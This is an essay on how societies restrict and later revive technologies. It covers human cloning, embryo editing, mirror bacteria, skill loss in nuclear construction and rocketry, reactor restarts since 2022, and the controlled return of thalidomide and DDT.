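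Twenty years later, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. They had put the nuclei of adult cells into 277 eggs and got one lamb. President Clinton quickly barred federal money for cloning people and gave a commission 90 days to study the question. The commission called cloning people "morally unacceptable" and recommended that Congress ban it for three to five years. Its members had trouble agreeing on the ethics, however, and Herzog and Parson note that its reasoning relied prominently on the health risks to the child, although ethical objections had driven the demand for a ban.

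But the risks of cloning can shrink as techniques improve. In 2018 a team in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly. The team transferred 79 embryos made from fetal cells and got two healthy animals. With adult cells, 181 embryos produced two babies that soon died. A 2016 study found that 13 cloned sheep, four of them from the same cells as Dolly, were ageing normally, which weakened an early fear that clones would age prematurely. Companies now clone pets and horses for paying customers.

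These results are still far from good enough to justify trying cloning on people, since most cloned embryos fail. They also have not made human cloning more acceptable to the public. Gallup has regularly asked Americans since 2001 whether human cloning is morally acceptable, and fewer than one in five have said yes in every poll.

The law on human cloning is less settled than public opinion. In 1998, after a scientist announced that he would clone a person before Congress could stop him, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over such attempts. It later said it would not allow any because of unresolved questions about safety. Congress never passed a ban, partly because medical researchers feared that a broad one would stop useful work on cloned cells. Some state laws define cloning so narrowly that they don't cover newer techniques. At the United Nations, nearly all governments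 opposed the birth of cloned children, but they failed to agree on a treaty because they disagreed about whether to ban cloned embryos for research too.

### Heritable genome editing

Doctors already use gene-editing tools such as CRISPR to change some of a patient's cells, for example to treat sickle cell disease. Editing an embryo is different because the person who grows from it can pass the changes on to children. *Trust in Science*, a 2017 paper, points out that when CRISPR made embryo editing practical, scientists responded much as they had in the 1970s, with private discussions, a published call for restraint and then a conference.

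An international summit in December 2015 set two conditions for going ahead. Researchers would have to show that the method was safe and effective, and there would have to be broad agreement in society that it was appropriate. Laboratory work cannot produce that agreement. *First Comes the Science* (Peterson and Nicholson, 2026) discusses both conditions.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV usually uses to enter cells. Their father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent a father from passing it on, so the girls gained little from the risk. The edits also failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people. In a video, He Jiankui compared the likely outcry to the panic over Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation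 (IVF), in 1978.

IVF shows that evidence can weaken a moral objection. Critics had called it unnatural as well as dangerous, and Britain's Medical Research Council had refused to fund it. The birth of a healthy baby changed many minds within weeks. But IVF gave infertile couples something they badly wanted, whereas He Jiankui's experiment with gene-edited babies was secret, medically unnecessary and badly done. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos.

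In 2019 the geneticist Eric Lander and colleagues, including Berg, asked countries to pledge voluntarily not to allow pregnancies with edited embryos for a fixed period. Dratwa and Prainsack point out in *Scientists call for a moratorium on heritable genome editing* that people usually call for a moratorium when they do not object to a technology in principle. A time limit makes sense to someone waiting for better data, but not to someone who thinks nobody should ever redesign their descendants.

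In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents companies, proposed a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing. Many of their members develop treatments that edit patients' cells without affecting their children. The three groups were sincerely concerned about safety, but they also had an interest in protecting their field from another scandal. That same month, doctors in Philadelphia reported that they had treated a baby with an edit designed for him alone, which showed that some genetic diseases might be treatable without editing embryos.

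Start-ups entered the field anyway. Manhattan Genomics announced plans to correct disease genes in embryos, and Preventive said in October 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether this could be safe. Preventive said it would not attempt a pregnancy until research showed that the procedure was safe. Demand may be limited, because most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one.

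As of April 2026 there was still no single global regulator, according to Peterson and Nicholson, who work on solar geoengineering governance. Some countries let scientists edit embryos in the laboratory but restrict pregnancies with those embryos. Others are stricter, and a company could look for a country with weaker rules.

### What would remain if the methods were safe?

The answer differs from rule to rule, because only some of them depend on safety.

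| Rule or proposal | Does it depend on safety? | If the method became safe |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's refusal to allow human cloning | Yes | The agency would lose its stated reason |
| US budget clause on edited embryos, since 2015 | No | The FDA could not consider an application while Congress kept renewing the clause |
| Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on medicine and human rights | No | Heritable editing and human cloning would stay illegal for countries that accepted the relevant terms |
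| Conditions of the 2015 summit | Partly | Supporters would still need broad agreement in society |
| Ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 | Largely | Its supporters would need another reason to extend it |

Evidence that cloning is safe would therefore be more likely to change American policy than American opinion. If a company gave the FDA convincing safety data, opponents would have to persuade Congress to ban cloning on moral grounds, which they have so far failed to do. The restriction might survive, but it would have to rest openly on a taboo.

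The grounds for a restriction can shift from risk to other objections, or the reverse. European governments first banned GM crops as a risk and later gained the right to ban them for other reasons. The debate over heritable editing moved the other way in 2020, when a commission convened by the American science academies and Britain's Royal Society set out technical conditions for a first use, initially limited to serious single-gene diseases. The report offered little to people who object on principle, because it treated the question as one of when and how to proceed.

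A restriction can also keep a procedure for approving research while making it impossible to complete. In 1975 the American government lifted its suspension of funding for research on embryos and fetuses, but required an ethics board to review the proposals. Herzog and Parson report that the board's charter and funding expired in 1980 and nobody renewed them, so the rule still required an approval that no one could give.

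### When the forbidden act is the evidence

To be reasonably confident that editing an embryo seriously harms fewer than one child in a hundred, doctors would need to follow around 300 edited children for many years and find no serious harm in any of them. If the true rate were exactly one in a hundred, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no harm in 300 births (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). A ban on pregnancies prevents doctors from gathering that evidence. Experiments on animals and laboratory embryos can't show how a child will grow up, though they can reveal many problems. In 2020, for example, researchers at Columbia University found that cutting DNA in human embryos often made them lose part or all of a chromosome.

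Since the mid-1990s the US Congress has barred federal money for research that destroys embryos. Much of the safety evidence may therefore come from companies with a stake in the answer, which would give opponents a reason to distrust it.

Recombinant DNA research avoided this problem because scientists could resume in stages, starting with weakened bacteria, and learn from each stage. They have since done millions of experiments without a hazardous incident, according to Herzog and Parson. By the same arithmetic, a million safe experiments suggest an accident rate below about three in a million, if the experiments are comparable and someone would have noticed an accident. Opponents of outdoor geoengineering tests have blocked even small steps like these.

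### Mirror-image bacteria

Mirror-image bacteria are a harder case because even one escape might cause widespread harm. Many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

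CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* recounts that 38 scientists warned of the dangers of mirror bacteria in December 2024. Some of them had worked towards making mirror cells. They proposed that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders should not support attempts. They did not ask for a ban on mirror molecules, which might make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

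Mirror life is still hypothetical, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts it perhaps ten to thirty years away. Scientists debated the issue in Paris and Manchester in 2025. Almost everyone now agrees that creating mirror life is a very bad idea, says the synthetic biologist John Glass, quoted in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). But Ireland adds that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect. In June 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reported that some scientists were pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions on the research. In November, Glickstein still described policy discussions as emerging.

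The main disagreement is about where research should stop. Cells use ribosomes to make proteins. A mirror ribosome would let chemists produce mirror drugs much more easily, and it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. A limit on the finished organism would barely affect researchers today, while leaving others free to do most of the preparatory work. A limit on mirror ribosomes would be safer, but it would give drug developers a reason to oppose it.

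This restraint is easier to keep than a ban on a working product, since no company sells mirror bacteria and very few laboratories could try to make them. It is also risk-based and has a stated condition for lifting it. Researchers can test parts of the danger without building the organism, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins or checking whether ordinary bacteria can live on the few nutrients that have no handedness. If the immune cells responded strongly and the bacteria starved, the case for restraint would weaken. But such tests cannot show how a whole mirror bacterium would behave in soil or in a human body, and the people who proposed the restraint would probably want to know that before anyone made one.

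## When does a slowdown feed on itself?

When an industry stops making something, its workers take other jobs and its suppliers close. The next unit then costs more, so fewer customers order one and more skills disappear. How far this goes depends on how quickly the industry loses skills and how many customers the higher price drives away. Restraint over mirror bacteria destroys no working skills, because nobody has ever made these bacteria.

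### Learning and forgetting

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that building a plane took about 20 per cent less labour and material each time total output doubled. Economists describe this with a learning curve:

C = C1 × Q^(−b)

C is the cost of the latest unit, C1 is the cost of the first, Q is the number built so far, and b measures how fast costs fall. If the unit cost falls by 20 per cent each time Q doubles, b is about 0.32. At that rate, if the first unit costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth about 51.

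In this formula, experience can only grow. If an industry instead loses 10 per cent of its experience each year, then after a 20-year gap in building, the experience from eight units shrinks to that of about one (8 × 0.9^20 ≈ 0.97), and the next unit costs about 100 again.

Costs can also rise when production slows without stopping. An industry that builds ten units a year and loses 10 per cent of its experience a year ends up with 100 units' worth of experience, because at that level it gains as much as it loses. If production falls to five units a year, its experience gradually falls to 50 units' worth, and each unit costs 25 per cent more.

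Suppose a recession would halve orders if prices stayed the same. Fewer orders raise costs, which drives away more customers and raises costs again. If costs rise b per cent for each 1 per cent fall in orders, and orders fall e per cent for each 1 per cent rise in cost, orders eventually settle at 0.5^(1/(1 − e × b)) of their old level.

| Orders lost for each 1% rise in cost | Where orders settle |
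|---|---|
| None | 50% of the old level |
| 1% | 36% |
| 2% | 14% |
| More than about 3.1% | They keep falling |

Customers with a good substitute are more sensitive to price, so the industry that supplies them is more likely to spiral downwards. An electricity company can order a coal or gas plant instead of a reactor, but a navy that wants a nuclear submarine needs a reactor.

The rate of forgetting is hard to measure. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* examines the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took only about one-sixth as many labour hours as the first. Labour hours per plane then rose again, even though Lockheed's total output kept growing.

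Benkard found that an ordinary learning curve fitted the first 112 planes well and the later ones badly. In the model that fitted best, Lockheed kept only 61 per cent of its experience from one year to the next. At that rate, seven-eighths of it would be gone in a little over four years. Lockheed's output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, and its union contract let senior workers move into other people's jobs when the workforce changed. One vacancy could lead to as many as ten people changing jobs.

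Lockheed also lost experience when it changed the product. Benkard estimated that only about 70 per cent of the work on a shorter version of the plane overlapped with work on the original.

Evidence from wartime shipyards is more disputed. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated that American yards building Liberty cargo ships lost about a quarter of their experience every month, which would leave about 3 per cent after a year. Thompson (2007) used National Archives records to allow for changes in what the yards were building, and found much less forgetting, possibly none. The 10 per cent in the example above is therefore only illustrative, and no single rate will suit every industry.

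### American nuclear power

American utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973, more than in any other year, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. They ordered 28 in 1974, 13 over the next four years, and none in 1979.

Orders for nuclear reactors in the United States had already collapsed by 28 March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. People often blame this accident for ending the country's nuclear construction, but Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40 per cent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before it. By 1998 utilities had cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one ordered after 1973, according to Congressional Digest's *U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (1998).

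The industry then went through the steps of a self-reinforcing decline:

1. Utilities stopped ordering because reactors cost too much and they no longer needed the electricity.
2. Suppliers left the business, and experienced engineers and builders retired or moved to other work.
3. The next project had to train workers and find suppliers again, so it ran late and over budget.
4. Other utilities saw the result and did not order.

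The number of American suppliers with nuclear quality certificates fell from about 400 in the 1980s to about 80 by 2008. When Georgia Power and its partners built two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the reactor vessels came from South Korea.

In 2007, as utilities were planning new reactors, Koomey and Hultman published *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005*, which calculated what electricity from 99 existing reactors had cost. They argued that anyone forecasting a cost far from the historical median should have to justify it. The Vogtle expansion was first estimated at $14 billion. Its two reactors cost roughly $35 billion and started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. Utilities in South Carolina abandoned a similar pair at the VC Summer plant in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

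Workers on these two projects installed steel three to four times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly, according to *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020). The paper lists gaps in skills and training, and extra quality checks on factory-made sections, among the possible causes.

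Lost skills explain only part of the cost. The reactors were a new design with a separate steel containment vessel, the structure that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its steel was five times as thick as in the older design, and Eash-Gates and colleagues found that this contributed more than anything else to the rise in the direct cost of containment after 1987. The thicker steel would have added to the cost even with an experienced workforce. Companies that have tried since 2022 to restart closed reactors avoid most of this construction work.

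Forgetting also cannot explain why costs began to rise, because they were already rising while the industry was building fast. Across 107 American plants, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs more than doubled with each doubling of total capacity, the opposite of a normal learning curve. A mixture of designs could have hidden some learning, so they also looked at four standard designs separately. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

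### Rules, demand, interest rates and management

Tighter safety rules raised costs, especially for plants already under construction. Eash-Gates and colleagues traced 72 per cent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. According to a government cost database, the causes of the rise in indirect costs included new safety rules, designs that kept changing to meet them, and low morale. The rate at which workers installed materials dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980, just after the accident.

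Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed about 30 per cent of the increase in the cost of containment buildings between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interfering with construction. The full effect of regulation was probably larger, since some redesigns were partly for safety, but the researchers could not separate that effect from other causes.

In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, Koomey and Hultman examine the common argument that safety rules written after the accident made reactors too expensive to compete. That argument applies better to half-built plants than to new orders. Orders might have recovered in the 1980s without the accident, but utilities had other reasons not to order reactors.

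Orders for new power plants collapsed mainly because utilities had too much capacity, which fits the timing better than any other explanation. According to Koomey and Hultman, electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year until the early 1970s, then by about 3 per cent a year after the oil crises. Utilities usually aimed for 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than peak demand, but the surplus reached 27 per cent in 1974 and 35 per cent in 1975, just as orders collapsed.

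Interest rates peaked at around 20 per cent between 1979 and 1981, too late to explain the fall in orders, but they made delays very expensive. Suppose a plant costs 100 before interest and the owner spends the money evenly over six years. At 5 per cent interest, the plant has cost about 116 by completion. If construction takes twelve years at 10 per cent, the total is about 187.

Poor management added to the delays. Koomey and Hultman note that many companies started building with as little as 10 per cent of the design complete. In interviews that Eash-Gates and colleagues cite, skilled workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mostly because of problems such as missing tools and materials, crowded work areas and clashes between crews. Some companies did much better under the same regulator. Florida's St Lucie 2 reactor took only six years to build, even though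 it was under construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

Koomey and Hultman doubt that anyone will ever work out exactly how much each cause contributed. The timing suggests that weak demand stopped reactor orders, while safety rules, interest rates and bad management made the remaining plants more expensive. By the time utilities wanted reactors again, the loss of skills and suppliers had made a revival harder.

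### France and South Korea

France is a useful check on the regulatory explanation. It built 58 reactors of related designs under one state-owned utility, with stable rules and no accident like Three Mile Island. Even so, *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009) estimated that the inflation-adjusted cost per kilowatt of the last reactors was about 3.5 times that of the first. Average construction time rose from 63 to 126 months.

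Grubler mainly blames design changes for the rising cost of French reactors. The French moved to larger reactors and replaced parts of a proven American design with their own, so they lost some of the benefit of repetition. Planners had also ordered too many plants, and after 1981 they stretched out construction, partly to keep skilled people and factories working. They accepted higher costs to avoid losing skills later.

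*Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, by Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, used later figures from France's national auditors and found that earlier studies had overstated the rise in reactor construction costs. Larger reactors did cost more, but builders got better at making reactors of the same size and type. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that the auditors left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. The omission would change the trend only if those costs fell more heavily on some generations of reactors than on others.

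South Korea seems to have steadily lowered the cost of building reactors, unlike France and the United States. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus gathered costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and found that costs fell continuously only in South Korea, according to *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary by the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power. The country began by importing large, proven reactors and later developed its own design. One company designs, builds, owns and runs the plants, so it can use what it learns on one project in the next. South Korea also kept building through the decades when American construction stopped.

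Koomey and colleagues point out that the Korean figures come from the utility itself and that nobody has independently audited them. The study also compared "overnight" costs, which leave out interest and so hide the cost of delays, though South Korea built its reactors relatively quickly. In 2012 and 2013, South Korean investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts, so some of the savings may have come from poor checks. The Korean case is therefore good evidence that steady building can prevent an American-style collapse, but weaker evidence of how much it saves.

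### The Moon rocket

NASA's Saturn V rocket flew 13 times between 1967 and 1973 and carried astronauts to the Moon. In 1968, the agency decided to stop production after 15 rockets. After December 1972, no crew travelled beyond low Earth orbit until Artemis II flew around the Moon in 2026.

NASA kept the Saturn V blueprints on microfilm, but they would not have been enough to restart production. Suppliers had closed or stopped making the parts, and some of the work had depended on the skills of the people who did it. In 2013 NASA engineers took apart an F-1, the rocket's main engine, and found that the builders had made small adjustments by hand that the drawings did not show.

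But the gap had more to do with politics and funding than with lost skills. The United States had beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon, and NASA's share of federal spending fell from more than 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent in 1975. NASA's next spacecraft, the Space Shuttle, could not leave low Earth orbit. President George W. Bush proposed a return to the Moon in 2004, but President Obama cancelled the resulting programme in 2010 because it was late and underfunded.

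Lost skills did affect the choice of replacement. Instead of reviving the Saturn V, NASA built the Artemis rocket with engines and boosters from the Shuttle, which still had suppliers and experienced staff. This unbroken supply chain did not make the return quick or cheap. The new rocket first flew in 2022, more than a decade after Congress ordered it.

### Knowledge in people's hands and heads

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have not written down or cannot fully write down. In 1995 Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used interviews with American nuclear weapons designers to argue that this knowledge matters even in a field full of equations and computer programs. Designers had learned from colleagues and tests how to judge which simplifications to trust. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers retired without training successors, the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear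 weapons, and a later government would have to rediscover much of this knowledge.

Soviet scientists had detailed information from Klaus Fuchs and still took about as long as the Manhattan Project to build a bomb. Britain also took several years, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. A shortage of nuclear material also slowed these programmes, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only cause of the delays. Young physicists at Livermore designed a credible bomb from public information, which shows that a basic design is easier to recover than the ability to build a reliable modern warhead.

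Around 1989, the American government stopped making a warhead material code-named Fogbank. When it needed more in the 2000s, nearly all the experts had left and few records remained. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old process, but the material did not work properly. They eventually discovered that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential. The original workers had not known this, so even perfect notes would have left it out.

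Technologies are safest from this kind of loss when people can reproduce them without the original makers' know-how. Volunteers in Europe could rebuild the encryption program PGP from a printed book because a computer can follow source code without its author's judgement. Seeds copy themselves, so a plant breeder can grow a GM variety without knowing how its makers inserted the gene. A pause in AI would likewise leave code and trained models intact, though the teams that know how to build the next models might break up.

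Skills can also survive because people use them elsewhere. Air forces kept flying supersonic aircraft after Concorde retired, so a company building a new airliner could still hire engineers who understood supersonic flight. Short pauses also do little damage. The recombinant DNA moratorium lasted seven months, long enough for a field to lose about 6 per cent of its experience at a rate of 10 per cent a year, or about 25 per cent at Lockheed's rate. The real loss was probably smaller, since biologists kept using many of the same techniques in experiments the moratorium did not cover.

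## What brings a stalled technology back?

A field that has kept its skills can still stay stalled until something outside it changes. A war, an epidemic or a jump in demand can raise the value of a restricted technology, weaken its opponents, or let officials change course without admitting they were wrong. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 did all three for nuclear power in Europe. Gas became scarce and expensive, parties that wanted reactors closed had to explain what would replace their electricity, and ministers could present a reversal as a response to the invasion.

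### Nuclear power since 2022

A 2003 law would have closed all seven of Belgium's reactors by 2025. In March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a coalition that included two Green parties decided to run the newest two, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, for ten more years. Parliament repealed the phase-out in May 2025.

The other five reactors closed anyway between September 2022 and the end of 2025, two of them after the repeal. Their French owner, Engie, wanted to get out of nuclear power. It extended the lives of the newest two only through a joint venture with the state, and only after the government agreed to cap Engie's nuclear waste bill at €15 billion.

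The Belgian government now wants to buy all seven reactors, including the closed ones. Prime Minister Bart De Wever has drafted laws to force a takeover if the talks fail, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026). In early November the two sides gave themselves until 12 December to agree on the main terms, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026).

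Japan's nuclear revival began before the energy crisis. The country had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident, and by May 2012 none was running. Ten had restarted by the end of 2021. Five more, with a combined capacity of about 4.5 gigawatts, restarted between 2023 and January 2026.

The crisis made further restarts easier to defend. In February 2023 an Asahi newspaper poll found majority support for restarts for the first time since the accident. That year parliament let reactors run past 60 years by not counting time they had spent shut down. In its 2025 energy plan, the government called for using existing reactors as much as possible because it expected AI data centres to need more electricity, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026), a Spanish-language survey of Japan's plants.

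Even so, the latest restart took years. Japan's regulator cleared reactor 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, in 2017. It then barred the owner, TEPCO, from running the plant until the end of 2023 because of security failures, and the local governor consented only in late 2025. The plant is one of three whose cooling pools for used fuel will be full in five years, according to an industry federation cited in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026).

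A new scandal can also undo some of the progress. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric Power had falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant. In September the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors there. Its president and chairman also resigned.

In the United States, demand for electricity mattered more than the war. *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three plants closed between 2019 and 2022, largely because their power cost too much. Technology companies will now pay a premium for a large, steady supply of carbon-free electricity. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, and in 2025 Google signed a similar deal for Duane Arnold in Iowa.

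If the Three Mile Island reactor runs 90 per cent of the time, it will produce about 6.6 million megawatt-hours a year. The owner, Constellation, would then earn about $66 million more a year for every extra $10 that Microsoft pays per megawatt-hour.

Government support explains the restart of the Palisades plant in Michigan better than data centres do. Entergy closed the plant in May 2022 and sold it to Holtec, which planned to dismantle it. State officials wanted to keep the jobs and the electricity, so they encouraged Holtec to reopen the plant and gave the company money. Two electricity cooperatives agreed to buy the power, and the Biden administration approved a $1.5 billion loan, which the Trump administration kept paying out. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan congressman who had voted against the bill that funded the restart, joined the energy secretary's tour of the plant in October 2026,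 as Arney reported in *U.S. Energy Secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026* (2026).

The secretary hoped Palisades would restart by the end of November. On 30 November its reactor was fully fueled but still in cold shutdown, and it had to pass more tests before it could generate electricity, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). The Associated Press knows of no commercial reactor anywhere that has generated power again after its owner began decommissioning it.

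| Plant | Capacity | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reopened or reopening** | | |
| Five Japanese reactors | 4.5 GW | Restarted between 2023 and January 2026 |
| Palisades, Michigan | 0.8 GW | Fuelled but not yet generating |
| Three Mile Island 1, Pennsylvania | 0.8 GW | Due in 2027 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 0.6 GW | Owner's 2025 plan was to restart in 2029 |
| **Kept open longer** | | |
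| Doel 4 and Tihange 3, Belgium | 2 GW | Extended to 2035 |
| Diablo Canyon, California | 2.2 GW | Extended to 2030 under a 2022 state law |
| **New** | | |
| Clinch River, Tennessee | 0.3 GW | Has a construction permit |
| Long Mott, Texas | 0.3 GW | Has a construction permit, but no decision to build |
| Japanese replacement reactors | Two to five reactors | Government target for the 2040s |

New plants are much further behind. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, took 14 months to approve construction of the country's first small modular reactor, at Clinch River (NRC, 2026). In November the NRC issued its third construction permit of the year for an advanced reactor project, which covers four reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas. Simon August (2026) reports in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump as Democrats Prepare to Take Over* that Dow said the permit did not mean it had decided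 to build them.

Japan's industry ministry thinks the country needs to rebuild 11 to 14 reactors by the 2050s, according to Reuters' *Japan proposes rebuilding ageing nuclear plants to meet power demand* (2026). Japanese power companies are hesitant, Ziegler reported in *Japans Pläne für neue Atomreaktoren stoßen bei Stromkonzernen auf Zurückhaltung* (2026).

### What a shock needs

The nuclear cases suggest that a shock revives a technology quickly only if surviving capacity, a buyer and a legal way to resume already exist or are easy to arrange.

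A stalled technology is cheaper to revive when its old plants can be restarted. Constellation expected to spend $1.6 billion restarting Three Mile Island, or about $1,900 per kilowatt, roughly an eighth of the cost per kilowatt of the new Vogtle reactors. Holtec had begun decommissioning Palisades but had done nothing irreversible, so the plant could still be restarted. Italy's Senate approved a return to nuclear power in September 2026, but the country shut its last reactors in 1990 and has none it can restart.

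A plant's connection to the grid matters too. Federal regulators let Constellation move 760 megawatts of connection rights to Three Mile Island from another plant, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). (Crane is the plant's new name.)

For a stalled technology to come back, a buyer has to want it enough to pay the firm that would supply it. Belgium had nuclear reactors and a political majority for keeping them, but their owner wanted to leave the business, and five closed before the state offered to take the reactors over.

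Officials can sometimes create a legal route where none exists. American rules did not provide for restarting a reactor once its owner had told the regulator that it had closed for good. Holtec asked the regulator for an exemption and received it in 2025. Constellation is using the same method, with an exemption request and three licence amendments (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). Finland and Poland did not need a new legal route out of the landmine treaty, because it let them leave by giving notice.

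Public money makes it harder to tell how much of the revival demand alone could have produced. The federal government is lending up to $4.4 billion for the three American restarts. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the Associated Press that the money should go towards safety, because engineers designed these plants for the natural disasters of an earlier era. A storm damaged Duane Arnold in 2020, two months before it was due to close.

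### Thalidomide

Restarted reactors do the same job as before, but some restricted technologies come back for only one purpose. The West German company Grünenthal started selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, many of them born with short or missing limbs, before companies withdrew it in the early 1960s. It did not go on sale in the United States at that time because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of its safety.

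In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave thalidomide to a leprosy patient who could not sleep because of a painful inflammation called erythema nodosum leprosum. To his surprise, the inflammation quickly improved. Doctors in several countries kept using the drug for this complication, but few Americans had leprosy, so companies had little reason to seek approval in the United States.

The AIDS epidemic created demand for thalidomide. By the early 1990s American patients were buying it illegally to treat severe weight loss and mouth ulcers, and nobody was checking whether they might become pregnant. The FDA preferred a legal supply that it could control, and in July 1998 it approved the drug for the leprosy complication.

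Celgene, which sold thalidomide, had to register every doctor, pharmacy and patient involved. Women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests and use two forms of contraception, and pharmacists could supply only 28 days' worth at a time. Randy Warren, who led a Canadian association of thalidomide survivors, did not want the drug back but thought a controlled supply was safer than a black market.

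After the approval, American doctors could also prescribe the drug for other conditions, and most of it soon went to cancer patients. In 2006 the FDA approved it for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The pregnancy rules still applied to every patient, whatever the illness, so the drug's uses could multiply without weakening the protection against birth defects. Results were worse where controls were looser. Researchers identified 34 affected babies born in South America after 1965, mostly in Brazil, where leprosy was common.

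### DDT

The United States banned nearly all uses of the insecticide DDT in 1972. DDT builds up in animals and thins the eggshells of birds such as eagles. Many other countries also stopped farmers from using it, but some kept spraying it inside houses, where malaria mosquitoes rest on the walls after biting.

Governments negotiating a treaty on long-lasting pollutants in the late 1990s considered banning DDT altogether. Malaria specialists objected, and events in South Africa supported their case. The country had replaced DDT with other insecticides in 1996, and mosquitoes resistant to the replacements spread. Malaria cases rose from fewer than 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000. South Africa then brought DDT back, and cases fell by more than half within a year. It also introduced a better malaria drug in 2001, so DDT was not the only cause of the decline.

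The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty, allows countries to use DDT only against insects that carry disease. In September 2006 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended spraying it indoors, including in places with constant, heavy malaria transmission. The WHO had never banned this use, but for years it had done little to promote it.

Indoor spraying needs very little DDT. At the WHO's maximum dose of 2 grams per square metre, a house with 200 square metres of wall and ceiling takes 400 grams. The 36,000 tonnes that Americans used in 1959, the peak year, would have treated about 90 million such houses.

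The exemption for malaria control removed the strongest argument against the wider DDT ban, since nobody could fairly say that the ban left children to die of malaria. It also gave health officials no reason to campaign for farmers to be allowed DDT. Farmers have sometimes obtained DDT meant for malaria control, but the WHO's support did not lead to a general revival. Worldwide use against disease fell by about 30 per cent between 2001 and 2014, as mosquitoes became resistant and other methods improved.

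### Deliberate infection during Covid-19

The pandemic greatly raised the value of faster vaccine trials, yet human challenge trials did not speed up the first vaccines. In an ordinary trial, researchers vaccinate half of a large group and wait for people to catch the disease. Pfizer's trial enrolled about 44,000 people and had recorded 170 cases by its main analysis, 162 of them in the placebo group. A challenge trial could give 50 people a vaccine and 50 a placebo, then expose all of them to the virus. If half the placebo group fell ill and the vaccine was 90 per cent effective, researchers would expect about 25 cases there and two or three among the vaccinated.

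In March 2020, Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed testing COVID-19 vaccines in human challenge trials, which deliberately expose volunteers to the virus. They thought this could save many months, while AI Impacts later estimated a saving of more than one month. Ordinary trials turned out to be quick because the virus was spreading so widely. Pfizer's took about fifteen weeks from the first injection of its main phase to its first results.

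Preparing a challenge trial was slow by comparison. Researchers had to manufacture a suitable strain of the virus and find a dose that would infect people without making them very ill. Britain announced funding in October 2020, and a London team infected its first volunteers in March 2021, when more than 20 million people in Britain had already received a vaccine. The study, which did not test a vaccine, gave 36 healthy people aged 18 to 30 a tiny dose of the virus. About half became infected, and none became seriously ill.

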